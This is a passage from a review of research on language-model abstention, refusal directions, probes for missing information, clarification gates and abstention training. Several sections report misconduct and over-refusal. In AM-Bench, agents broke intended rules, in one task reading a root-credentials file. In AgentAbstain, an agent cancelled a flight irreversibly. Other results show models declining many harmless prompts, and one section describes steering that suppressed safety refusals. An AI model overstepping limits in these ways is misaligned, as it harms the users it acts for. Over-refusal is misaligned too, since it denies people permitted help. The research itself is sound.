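Probes trained on the safety prompts correctly classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts, but probes trained on the knowledge prompts correctly classified only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. This gap appeared in all six models and in the later checks.

Son and colleagues take this gap to mean that safety refusal relies more on the shared part, while abstention depends more on a separate judgement about whether the model can answer. The gap may also reflect a shortcut in the knowledge prompts, which name invented or unverifiable targets while their answerable partners name real ones. A probe can therefore learn to detect unfamiliar names, a clue that the safety prompts don't offer. Because Son and colleagues measured accuracy at a fixed threshold, a shift in the scores may also explain part of the gap.

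### Why the angles differ

The choice of model can't explain the disagreement. Aaliyan, in *Two Refusals or One?* (2026), compared safety refusal with abstention on questions beyond a model's knowledge. In Gemma 2 9B, which Son and colleagues also tested, the cosine was 0.12 at the layer most relevant to safety, far below their 0.71. In Llama 3.1 8B, it averaged 0.05 across layers and never exceeded 0.18, so the choice of layer can't close the gap either. Here are the published values side by side:

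| Study | What the model should abstain on | Cosine with safety refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Aaliyan | Questions beyond its knowledge | −0.04 to 0.18 in the reported results |
| Du and Hu | Impossible maths and code | 0.02 to 0.13 |
| Itai and colleagues | Questions about invented names | 0.19 |
| Lim and colleagues | Three datasets, using their shared direction | 0.25 to 0.68 |
| Son and colleagues | Requests about invented or unverifiable targets | 0.70 to 0.79 |

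One likely cause is how Son and colleagues selected their prompts. They started with 269 sets and kept the 213 in which all six models declined both prompts in the left-hand column and answered both in the right-hand column. Each direction therefore points from prompts a model is about to answer to prompts it is about to decline. At the last token of the prompt, the hidden state may already reflect an opening such as "I'm sorry", which would be the same whether the model declines for lack of knowledge or for safety. Du and Hu's impossible prompts almost never led to a refusal, so their impossibility direction would not reflect such an opening.

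The two studies would be consistent if models recognise impossible maths and harmful requests in different ways but use much the same mechanism to decline both. Different kinds of unanswerable question show a similar pattern, in which recognition is partly separate but steering has similar effects.

The matched wording may also create some overlap. In the phone-number example, both rows replace a person with an institution, so both directions could include a signal for private information. All 20 topics in the collection, including surveillance, forged documents and cyberattacks, also call for some caution. A model might decline to find an invented person's phone number because the request looks intrusive, without detecting that the person doesn't exist. The selection required a refusal but not a particular reason for it. Son and colleagues checked that shared wording alone didn't make the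 prompts' hidden states similar, but that check doesn't cover a change shared by both rows.

The other studies may instead underestimate the overlap. If the abstention prompts are quiz questions and the safety prompts are instructions to do something harmful, the directions also capture differences in topic and style, which make them less alike. The true overlap is therefore probably between the extremes, and it may vary across forms of abstention. Joad and colleagues compared 11 kinds of declined request in one model and found that the safety-related directions were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete requests or for tasks beyond the model's abilities.

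### A small cosine doesn't guarantee independence

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first rises when a question has no answer, the second rises when a request is harmful, and the model declines if their sum exceeds 3. The numbers measure perpendicular directions, yet a large enough increase in either one makes the model decline. Later layers of a real model can combine signals in a similar way.

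In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) also argue that perpendicular safety-refusal directions need not be independent when someone intervenes on them. They found several independent directions that control refusal, so an abstention direction could have a low cosine similarity with the usual safety-refusal direction and still overlap with another refusal direction.

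Experiments that change behaviour are a better test of independence than angles, and their results are mixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, Aaliyan reduced safety refusals from 98% to 16% of harmful prompts, while abstention rose from 82% to 88%, a change small enough to be noise. Joad and colleagues likewise found that models with suppressed safety refusals still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, had no determinate answer or exceeded the model's abilities. But when Lim and colleagues suppressed abstention, safety refusal also weakened. Anyone who adjusts how often a model abstains should therefore test its safety again, even if the cosine is small.

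### Does training one behaviour teach the other?

Son and colleagues' preparatory experiments come closest to answering the practical question. Before choosing their final models, they trained separate copies for safety refusal alone and for abstention alone. They then tested both on TriviaQA, whose questions all have answers, and on harmless prompts from XSTest, which are worded so that they might look dangerous:

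| Model | Training | TriviaQA right | TriviaQA wrong | TriviaQA declined | Harmless prompts declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 63% | 20% | 17% | 26% |
| | Safety | 49% | 19% | 32% | 12% |
| | Abstention | 52% | 9% | 40% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Original | 45% | 30% | 25% | 35% |
| | Safety | 39% | 21% | 40% | 20% |
| | Abstention | 44% | 11% | 45% | 55% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Original | 68% | 20% | 12% | 83% |
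| | Safety | 45% | 13% | 42% | 80% |
| | Abstention | 53% | 9% | 37% | 69% |

Safety training made every model decline more quiz questions, but across the three models, about 71% of the extra declines replaced right answers. Since 72% of the original answers were right, declining questions at random would have had about the same result. Qwen did better than random and Llama did worse. Abstention training was more selective, with about 41% of the extra declines replacing right answers.

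Abstention training also made the models decline more harmful prompts, raising their refusal rate on the AdvBench set by 10 to 13 percentage points. But Llama and Qwen became much more likely to decline harmless prompts too. The safety training didn't have this side effect, probably because its dataset, FalseReject, also teaches models to answer harmless requests that look risky.

These figures are rough. The original models declined only 12% to 57% of the AdvBench prompts, whereas the models that Lim and colleagues tested declined nearly all of theirs, so the rates may depend heavily on the set-up. Training can also damage a model's general abilities, which would explain some of the lost correct answers. Still, the results fit a partly shared mechanism. Training a model to decline for either reason makes it more likely to decline overall, but safety training doesn't reliably teach it which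 questions it can't answer.

The order of training also mattered. Models that learned safety refusal first and abstention second declined 66% to 84% of the harmless XSTest prompts, while those trained in the reverse order declined 15% to 32%.

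## Can the signal tell a model when to ask for missing information?

Someone who asks the points puzzle can probably supply Eric's score, so asking for it is more useful than replying "I don't know". The same is true of most underspecified requests, which leave out something the model needs to do what the user wants. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) observes that people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, so the omissions aren't random. A more capable model doesn't solve this problem, because a model can be good at a task without knowing which version of it the user had in mind.

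Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, distinguish ambiguity from missing information. An ambiguous request has several valid readings, each with its own complete answer. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. A request with missing information has no answer until someone supplies that information. A model could answer the Annie question by naming all three actresses, but it couldn't list every possible total for the points puzzle. The boundary isn't sharp, since "Who was the president?" has many readings because it omits the country and the year.

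Asking also has drawbacks. Pu and colleagues mention the interruption, the delay while the model waits, and the loss of the user's trust if it asks too often. A useful signal would therefore have to indicate both when something is unclear and when a question is worth asking.

### Ambiguity and missing information inside a model

In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) compared how models process ambiguous words and general ones. They replaced pairs of words in recipes and children's stories with single invented words, then trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on the altered texts. "Structalade" could mean "structure" or "marmalade", so it was ambiguous. "Papango" could mean "mango" or "papaya", so it worked like a general term that leaves the type of fruit open.

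To see whether a model settled on one meaning, researchers measured its hidden state at the end of "This is another structalade, like the other one" and "This is another structalade, like the other marmalade". They compared both states with the state for "This is another marmalade, like the other one".

shift = cosine(sentence with the clue, reference) − cosine(sentence without it, reference)

The clue moved the state toward the intended meaning in the middle layers for ambiguous words, but made no difference for general words. Regneri and colleagues conclude that models resolve ambiguity but leave general terms underspecified. They acknowledge that mangoes and papayas may instead be so similar that there was little shift to detect. The sentence with the clue also ends in "marmalade", so the state may partly reflect that word rather than a new reading of "structalade". A general word also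 isn't the same as a missing fact, since a recipe may work with either fruit.

In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on actual questions. They paired ambiguous questions, such as "Who was the president in 1989?", with clearer versions, in this case the same question with "in Russia" added. Probes distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with 91% to 97% accuracy. Probes using only one number from the hidden state in Mistral and Gemma, or three in Llama, did nearly as well. Steering only those numbers made Llama ask for clarification or decline to answer on about half of the ambiguous questions it had previously answered, and the other two models on 12% to 24%.

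The clear version of a question usually has extra words that supply a detail such as a time or place, so these probes may be detecting wording. In Gemma, the signal was more than 90% accurate by the second layer, which would be consistent with a simple cue such as an added name or date. The study's baselines didn't include a word-count classifier. The study also counts a question as ambiguous when it lacks key context, so its questions don't clearly separate ambiguity from missing information. For example, "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" has several readings because it doesn't name the league. It is still unknown whether models represent ambiguity and missing information differently.

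Models seldom ask for clarification, whatever they represent internally. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten older models, up to GPT-4.1, on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When told to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When just given the questions, the Claude models asked for clarification most often, but on at most about 5% of them. Adding relevant Wikipedia passages made requests even rarer. Many of the models also called a large share of the clear questions ambiguous, so the recognition rates make their judgement look better than it was.

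### A conversation that reveals one fact per turn

In a conversation, a request can start out incomplete and become answerable later. Kamiński and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether a probe can detect this change. It contains 423 conversations with 1,661 labelled turns in total. Each conversation breaks a task into separate facts, which the user reveals one per turn in random order. The tasks are school maths problems, short Python functions and sentences that must report a set of data. A turn's label is "underspecified" until the user has revealed every fact the task requires, and "answerable" from then on. In about a fifth of the conversations, the task becomes answerable before the last turn, so a detector can't get every label right by marking only the last turn "answerable".

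In one conversation, Maria bakes 6 trays of 12 muffins, donates a quarter of them and sells the rest for $2 each, so she raises 54 × $2 = $108. The table shows how Qwen3.5-9B handles this conversation when a gate makes it ask a question whenever a probe estimates the probability of missing information at 0.5 or more.

| Turn | The user reveals | Enough to answer? | Probe's estimate | The model's reply |
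|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are 6 trays | No | 0.995 | Asks how many muffins a tray holds |
| 2 | Each tray holds 12 | No | 0.793 | Asks for the price |
| 3 | "The muffins I do sell go for $2 each" | No | 0.345 | Calculates $144, too early |
| 4 | A quarter go to charity first | Yes | 0.403 | Corrects the answer to $108 |

The probe gave the complete fourth turn a higher estimate of missing information than the incomplete third, so no threshold would have classified both correctly. The mistake is understandable, because by the third turn only the words "the muffins I do sell" hint that Maria won't sell them all. The labels depend on whether the script adds information later, which someone reading the conversation so far can't always tell.

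The conversations are synthetic. Eight of the researchers checked them and found that the lists of required facts often included ones that merely confirmed what anyone would assume. A language model then removed such facts from the lists, and the team dropped 81 of the 504 conversations.

### Single-question probes fail on dialogue

Kamiński and colleagues first tested their single-question probes on dialogue turns. These probes had transferred well between datasets whose questions were unanswerable for the same reason. In the middle and late layers, where the probes work best on single questions, AUROC was only 0.20 to 0.55 in three of the four models. Where it fell below 0.5, the probes tended to score complete turns as more underspecified than incomplete ones. The best results, 0.77 to 0.85, came from the first layer or two and partly reflected surface features of the text. In 74% to 98%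 of conversations, the probe classified the information as sufficient too early.

The models' own replies explain some of the failure, since they are part of the text that the hidden state represents. But removing them raised the best AUROC in Granite only from 0.79 to 0.83.

Probes trained on other conversations from the benchmark did much better. However, later turns are more likely to be complete, so a detector can score well by tracking how far the conversation has got. Kamiński and colleagues therefore also compared turns with the same number, for example only third turns:

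| Detector | AUROC, all turns | AUROC, same turn number (average of turns 2–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on dialogue | 0.925–0.935 | 0.79–0.81 |
| Word frequencies in the user's messages | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Turn number divided by the conversation's length | 0.934 | 0.81 |

The probe did no better than the word-frequency classifier when the turn number was fixed. The third detector is only for comparison, because a real system has no access to the number of messages still to come. Its score suggests that the probe could work by estimating from the content how many facts a task of that type usually involves. This could be useful in practice, but it isn't the same as detecting that a particular fact is missing.

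### A gate with a user who can answer

For the gate, Kamiński and colleagues used probes that had not been trained on the conversation being tested, and converted each score into a probability. When the gate was triggered, they added an instruction for the model to ask one question about the most important missing fact.

Another language model played the user, but only by choosing which unrevealed fact answered the question. The simulated user then sent that fact word for word, or replied that there were no further details if none fitted. A person checked 60 exchanges and found the choice right in 56. After each exchange, the script continued with whatever the user hadn't yet revealed.

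The table shows the percentage of conversations that ended with a correct result. In the recap method, the model restates everything the user has said and then gives its final answer. The random gate fires as often as the probe gate, but at random times.

| Method | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 76.4 | 59.8 | 50.6 | 81.1 |
| Prompt to ask when unsure | 75.9 | 81.1 | 45.9 | 76.6 |
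| Recap | 83.7 | 82.5 | 63.1 | 85.6 |
| Probe gate | 69.3 | 68.1 | 58.4 | 85.3 |
| Gate given the true labels | 72.1 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 86.1 |
| Random gate | 51.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 58.4 |
| Gate that asks until the script runs out | 82.0 | 71.9 | 75.4 | 91.5 |

Between 74% and 88% of the turns on which the probe gate fired were underspecified, compared with 54% to 58% for the random gate. Its success rate was also 14 to 28 percentage points higher than the random gate's. But it improved on plain generation only in Granite and Gemma. It lowered success in Qwen, and the difference in Ministral was too small to be clear. The recap, which doesn't ask the user anything, did at least as well as the probe gate in every model and beat it by more than 14 points in Qwen and Granite.

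### Why a better detector would add little

The gate given the true labels never misses an underspecified turn or fires on a complete one, but its success rate was at most 8 points higher than the probe gate's, and in Granite the two rates were the same. A perfect probe would therefore raise the success rate only slightly in this set-up.

One reason is that early answers did little harm. The probe gate missed 10% to 32% of underspecified turns, and the model usually answered those turns too soon. But as in the muffin conversation, it corrected its answer once the remaining facts arrived. In every model, conversations with an early answer ended correctly at a rate within 4 percentage points of those without one.

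This result depends on the script, which keeps revealing facts whatever the model says. A real user in Maria's position might see $144 and close the chat. The final score does not measure this risk. The probe gate reduced it by lowering the rate of early answers from between 92% and 99% under plain generation to between 23% and 69%. For users who act on the first answer, this reduction could matter more than success at the end of the conversation.

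The other reason is that the models often made poor use of the chance to ask. In Qwen, even the gate given the true labels did worse than plain generation. In 62% to 77% of the conversations with the probe gate, the model asked at least one question that none of the unrevealed facts could answer. The most persistent gate, which kept asking until the user had nothing left to reveal, was the best gate in every model. It can't be deployed because it depends on knowing the length of the script, but its results suggest that asking more persistently might help.

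### Agents rarely ask about what they weren't told

A wrong guess can do more harm when the model is an agent, which carries out tasks with tools such as file systems and web browsers. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and made the goal, context or constraints of each ambiguous or missing. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, in four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. With complete instructions, the agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs.

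| What was unclear | Asked, if ambiguous | Asked, if missing | Succeeded, if ambiguous | Succeeded, if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 13.2% | 31.8% | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context | 11.7% | 15.6% | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 5.8% | 4.9% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Agents noticed a missing goal more readily than an ambiguous one, perhaps because an ambiguous goal still gives them something to do. Pu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they removed details from tasks. Vague phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while deleting a detail entirely could make the gap easier to notice.

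Missing constraints are the hardest case. When the instructions left out a constraint, agents finished 77.5% of tasks but followed the intended rules in only 4.7% of runs. In one task, they read a file of root credentials after the rule against it was removed from the instructions. As with Maria's donation, nothing in the request shows that a rule is missing, so a signal computed from the request may not detect the omission. An agent could still ask before taking any action that people commonly restrict.

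The agents in this study got no replies to their questions. Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of replies by assigning each run that asked a question the same system's average success rate with complete instructions. On this estimate, success with missing goals would rise from 12.5% to 36.6%, but success with missing constraints would reach only 3.2% because so few runs asked. Agents using the NullClaw harness asked questions in 26.6% of underspecified runs, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for agents using the other three harnesses.

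Research agents, which search the web and write long reports, are no better at asking for missing information. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied how three researchers reworded their questions after a disappointing report, then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions. When all such details were removed, three agents' reports scored 26% to 65% lower on meeting the original request. Their citations supported the text about as well as before, so a reader would have had little warning that the report had missed the request. For example, when a question about treating bleeding after a tonsillectomy no longer mentioned surgery, the report discussed patients who cough up blood instead. Two of the agents asked for clarification in at most 2% of these cases and the third, GPT-5.4 with search tools, in 13% to 18%.

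The agents' searches did change, with fewer terms coming from the user's question and more from no visible source, which suggests that the models were filling the gaps from memory. The study proposes using the share of such unsourced terms as a warning sign, which wouldn't require access to hidden states.

### When agents can ask

Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking a simulated user questions. On one benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all 100 of the original tasks, counting a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. When details were deleted, it solved 47% without the tool and 78% with it. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of attempts and improved from 69% to 91%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked any.

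How often an agent asks questions is easy to change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when told that the user was waiting to help, but 124 when told that the user was busy, and its gain from asking fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points. Improving the questions is harder, and the most common fault was combining several questions into one.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) found that success on programming tasks often levelled off or fell as the number of questions rose. A model trained to ask relevant questions that users can answer matched GPT-5's success while asking 3.0 questions per task, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. Training can also help a model decide whether to ask. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly judged whether it needed to ask in 84% of all cases.

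Agents also need to recognize when to ask before they act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, each with one task the agent should carry out and a slightly altered version on which it should stop or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents noticed the problem only after doing damage, such as cancelling a flight they were told to cancel and rebook, then finding no suitable replacement. In 97 of the pairs, the reason to stop appears only once the agent has started using its tools. A probe that reads the hidden state at the end of the user's request would run too early to detect it, so a gate would have to check again before each action that the agent can't undo.

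## Do internal methods beat prompting, sampling and training?

Gates that use a model's hidden state usually improve on the unmodified model, but they don't reliably beat a one-line instruction to abstain. The most direct evidence comes from Kamiński and colleagues, who tested four models on 2,368 single questions from SUM, UMWP, SQuAD 2.0 and SelfAware, half of them unanswerable. They counted a reply as correct if the model abstained on an unanswerable question or answered an answerable one correctly. The last row of the table follows from the even split of the questions.

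| Correct replies (%) | Qwen3.5 9B | Granite 4.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B | Ministral 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | 37.8 | 37.8 | 42.7 | 31.5 |
| One-line instruction to abstain | 63.6 | 61.1 | 66.3 | 58.2 |
| Probe gate | 58.9 | 52.5 | 60.9 | 51.5 |
| Abstaining on everything | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Kamiński and colleagues gated each kind of question, such as maths, with a probe trained only on the other kinds. The test shows how well a gate would work on questions its developers hadn't prepared for. The gate beat plain generation by 15 to 21 points but trailed the instruction by 5 to 9. In Granite and Ministral, it was less than three points better than declining every question.

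### One threshold for different kinds of question

The main problem was the threshold. In Qwen and Granite, the gate fired on 94% to 99% of the maths problems and on none of the SQuAD questions. Within individual datasets, the probe still ranked questions better than chance in seven of eight cases.

The scores seem to have shifted between datasets. Lavi and colleagues had the same problem and largely corrected it by resetting the threshold for each dataset.

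Adjusting a single threshold for all questions didn't solve the problem. At 0.5, Qwen's gate abstained on 86% of unanswerable questions but also on 64% of answerable ones. At 0.9, it abstained on 48% of answerable questions but still got only 60.3% of all questions right. Granite's best result was 54.9%, at a much lower threshold. Separate thresholds for each kind of question would probably have helped, but the operator would need to know which kind each user is asking.

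### Asking the model

An instruction to abstain adds only a few tokens to each prompt. It needs no labelled data or access to the model's hidden states, so it works with models available only through a paid interface.

The effect of prompting depends heavily on the wording. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt told models to answer a multiple-choice question only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold. The wording used for GPT-4o hardly worked on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. At a threshold of 100%, 13 of 20 paraphrases made Gemma abstain on more than 80% of questions.

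Another option is to ask the model how confident it is and apply a threshold to its reply. Wagner asked models whether they could correctly answer each SelfAware question. The AUROC of their replies was 0.88 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.81 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.61 to 0.66 for the Qwen models. A classifier that saw only the words of the questions reached 0.87, so even the best of these results may reflect little more than SelfAware's distinctive wording. On CREPE's false premises, which are harder to detect from wording, asking the same question gave AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.66.

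### Agreement among several answers

A model that is guessing will often give different answers when asked repeatedly. Semantic entropy turns this into a score. The system samples several replies, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) log₂ *p*(*c*)

where *p*(*c*) is the share of replies in group *c*. Grouping by meaning keeps "NYC" and "New York City" from counting as a disagreement.

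*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen 0.5B, which was answering a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B. The model chose D with almost complete certainty. But five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, so the shares were 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2:

*H* = 0.4 × 1.322 + 3 × 0.2 × 2.322 = 1.92 bits

Five identical answers would have scored 0. The score of 1.92 exceeded the system's threshold of 1.34, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which answered correctly.

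Semantic entropy, which *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) credits to a 2023 paper by Kuhn and colleagues, requires the model to write five answers instead of one and another program to compare them. It also fails when a model makes the same mistake every time. On TruthfulQA's common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. *Knowing When to Quit* avoids repeated sampling by using the hidden state to estimate, while the model is still reasoning, how likely it is to reach a correct answer.

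Unanswerable questions pose a further problem, because low confidence can't distinguish them from hard questions. Wagner measured this with the probabilities of a single answer. The table gives average scores for Gemma 2 2B on SelfAware, in standard deviations from the mean:

| Question and reply | Confidence in the answer | Probe for answerability |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
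| Answerable, answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

A threshold on confidence would keep most of the correct answers, but it would treat unanswerable questions and wrong answers to answerable questions almost alike. The probe identified the unanswerable questions but did not detect wrong answers to answerable ones. A system that needs to avoid both kinds of mistake would therefore do best with both signals. The wording of SelfAware's questions makes the probe look better than it is, but it doesn't explain why confidence fails.

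### Training a model to say "I don't know"

An early training method, R-Tuning (2024), tests a model on a set of questions and fine-tunes it to express uncertainty on those it got wrong. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this testing is resource-intensive and that the resulting labels apply only to the version of the model tested. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) adds that abstention learned from example replies often fails to carry over to other subjects.

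Reinforcement learning avoids the fixed labels by scoring the model's replies during training. *TruthRL* (2025) gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. The model writes several replies to each question, and training reinforces those that score above their average.

Suppose one reply abstains and another is wrong. Under two-way scoring, every reply that isn't right scores −1, so the two tie and the model learns nothing from them. Under three-way scoring, the abstention scores 0 and the wrong reply −1, so the abstention is above their average and becomes more likely. In the experiments, two-way scoring soon reduced abstention to almost nothing, while three-way scoring preserved it.

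*KARL* (2026) reports that three-way scoring can also push a model to abstain too often early in training. When none of the replies to a hard question is right, every abstention scores higher than every answer. Once every reply in a group is an abstention, all the scores are equal, and training on that group does not move the model back towards answering.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a reward for abstaining that is roughly 1 minus the agent's estimated chance of success on the question. For example, abstaining would earn about 0.2 on a question the agent can answer 80% of the time and 0.9 on one it can answer 10% of the time. The training also lowers the reward if the agent starts abstaining too often.

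### Comparisons at equal coverage

Comparing a trained model with a gate is hard because the two usually answer different numbers of questions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of two hypothetical models, one that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first makes fewer errors and the second gives more right answers, but neither fact shows which is better at choosing when to abstain.

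Zhang and colleagues therefore adjusted each gate's threshold until its coverage matched that of the trained model. They then compared risk, the share of the answers given that are wrong. At equal coverage, a method can lower risk only by answering better or by withholding more of the answers that would have been wrong:

errors left = errors before − net corrections − wrong answers withheld

Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. Training corrects a net 4 of these, and the model then abstains on 20 questions, 16 of which it originally got wrong. This leaves 40 − 4 − 16 = 20 errors in 80 answers, a risk of 25%. A gate that abstained on the same 20 questions but corrected no answers would leave 24 errors in 80 answers, a risk of 30%.

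TruthRL's advantage turned out to come from better answers. When it abstained, the original model's answer would have been wrong 84.3% of the time. For a gate using semantic entropy on the original model, the figure was 84.6%. (A gate using only the average probability of the answer's tokens managed 59.5%.)

This suggested training a model for accuracy alone and adding a gate afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tried this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA without passages. UCPO in the table is a reinforcement-learning method that adjusts rewards during training to keep the model from abstaining too often.

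| Average risk (%) | At R-Tuning's coverage | At TruthRL's coverage | At UCPO's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained to abstain | 29.0 | 26.9 | 32.0 |
| Original model with semantic entropy | 23.6 | 31.3 | 24.6 |
| Original model with a probe | 24.8 | 31.5 | 26.1 |
| Accuracy-trained model with semantic entropy | 22.8 | 27.4 | 25.5 |
| Accuracy-trained model with a probe | 20.9 | 26.0 | 22.6 |

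In the original models, semantic entropy did slightly better than the probe but took several times as much compute to run. After accuracy training, the probe did better by 1.4 to 3.0 points. This training had weakened some of the models' own confidence signals, and the researchers refitted the probe to the trained model.

Training a model for accuracy and adding a probe has only a small advantage over TruthRL. Against three versions of TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining, this approach had lower risk in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average across all 27. That average reduction came entirely from the reasoning model, Qwen3-8B; on the other two models, risk was on average 0.3 points higher than with TruthRL.

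A gate's clearer advantage is that an operator can change its coverage by moving the threshold. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* reports that the size of the abstention reward gives similar control during training. But when Zhang and colleagues varied TruthRL's reward from −0.5 to 0.5, coverage changed by less than five points in eight of nine settings. Developers probably can't rely on the reward for fine adjustments.

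This comparison used only questions that have answers, so it tested whether a method can detect when a model doesn't know the answer. A method that does well here could still fail to detect that a question has no answer, such as the one about the sun's eyes.

### Training on a single problem

In *AbstentionOPSD*, Li and Gu (2026) used one problem to train reasoning models to abstain. The task is to find the price of a 36-minute payphone call when the rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the 16th minute, but the initial rate is missing. If that rate is *r* dollars a minute, the call costs 16*r* + 4 dollars.

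The method copies the effect of an instruction into the model's weights:

1. The model writes 32 replies to the problem without any instruction to abstain.
2. A frozen copy of the model reads the same replies, but its prompt includes an instruction to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it isn't. At each token, the copy gives its own probabilities for what should come next.
3. Training moves the model's probabilities *p* towards the copy's probabilities *q* by reducing the gap Σ *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)), averaged over the tokens of each reply.

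Suppose that at some point the model assigns 90% probability to assuming a rate and 10% to stopping, while the instructed copy assigns 40% and 60%. The gap is 0.9 log(0.9/0.4) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.6), or about 0.55. The gap would be zero if both assigned the same probabilities.

After ten updates, Li and Gu tested the models on 744 new questions about maths, history and science, 404 of them unanswerable. The models trained on one problem received no instruction during the test.

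| Model | Abstention: original | Abstention: instruction | Abstention: 1,120 training problems | Abstention: one training problem | Over-abstention: one training problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.5% | 69.6% | 67.1% | 64.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.0% | 74.8% | 76.7% | 86.1% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 78.7% | 79.0% | 85.9% | 2.6% |

Along with these gains, accuracy on answerable questions fell by three to four points in the two larger models. The smallest model did best after four updates, then got worse.

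Abstention increased only when the problem left out the rate. When Li and Gu restored the sentence giving the rate and trained Qwen3-4B on the solvable version, the model's abstention rate was 45.8%, about the same as before training. The problem didn't have to involve maths, however. Five short descriptions of situations with missing information, none containing a number, raised abstention to 77% on average, with 5.4% over-abstention.

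Training changed how the model responded to unanswerable questions more than its ability to recognize them. A probe fitted to the original Qwen3-4B worked about as well after training (AUROC 0.955) as before (0.957). Among unanswerable questions where the model's reasoning identified the problem, the share it answered anyway fell from 42.7% to 4.5%.

The payphone problem may have been a lucky choice, however. It gave an overall score of 86.6%, compared with 81.9% for the instruction alone. Four other unanswerable problems, including the two on which the model and its instructed copy disagreed most, gave 81.7% to 83.9%. Two problems on which the model and its copy hardly disagreed brought almost no improvement. Training on 672 unanswerable problems reached 86.0% with only 1.2% over-abstention, so a larger set may be safer where one is available.

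The method also requires a model that already responds to an instruction to abstain, and Li and Gu tested it only on Qwen3 models. Training lowered the entropy of the models' next-token probabilities, but Gu and colleagues found that entropy rose after they taught models to judge whether a question is answerable before solving it. A change in entropy is therefore a poor sign of whether a model has learned to abstain.

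### Answering and abstaining in one pass

A gate can share the computation that produces the answer, so it need not slow the model down. This becomes harder if developers also edit the hidden states to improve the answers, because the edits disturb the signal that the gate uses. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, combined three parts to get around this:

- A small added network edits the hidden states in three middle layers. It learns only from correct answers.
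- Another small network reconstructs what the hidden state would have been without the edit. It needs no labels, because running the model with and without the edit supplies the training examples.
- A direction, computed by subtracting averages, scores the reconstructed state. If the score suggests that the context is insufficient, the system abstains.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, editing the states lowered the direction's AUROC from 0.919 to 0.836 on a dataset that neither part was trained on. Reconstruction raised it to 0.888.

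In the main test, models had to choose the more plausible of two explanations for a pair of observations. A quarter of the cases had unrelated text in place of both observations, and the right response was to abstain. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model never abstained and scored 37.5%. The added network alone raised this to 59.0%, the direction alone to 56.0%, and the full system to 75.3%, the same score as running the model twice. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the direction alone reached 82.8% and the full system 85.8%.

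Luo and colleagues set the threshold so that the system would abstain on a quarter of the cases, which was the true share of insufficient ones. That figure wouldn't be available to a real system. The score also combines wrong answers with needless abstentions, so it doesn't give the over-abstention rate.

On four datasets of questions about passages, the system beat the original model's replies in 31 of 36 comparisons. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 62.2% to 84.9% on RepLiQA, but only from 82.6% to 83.5% on SQuAD 2.0. Some of the improvement came from better answers, because the added network had trained on each dataset's answerable questions.

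### Stopping when the reasoning shows doubt

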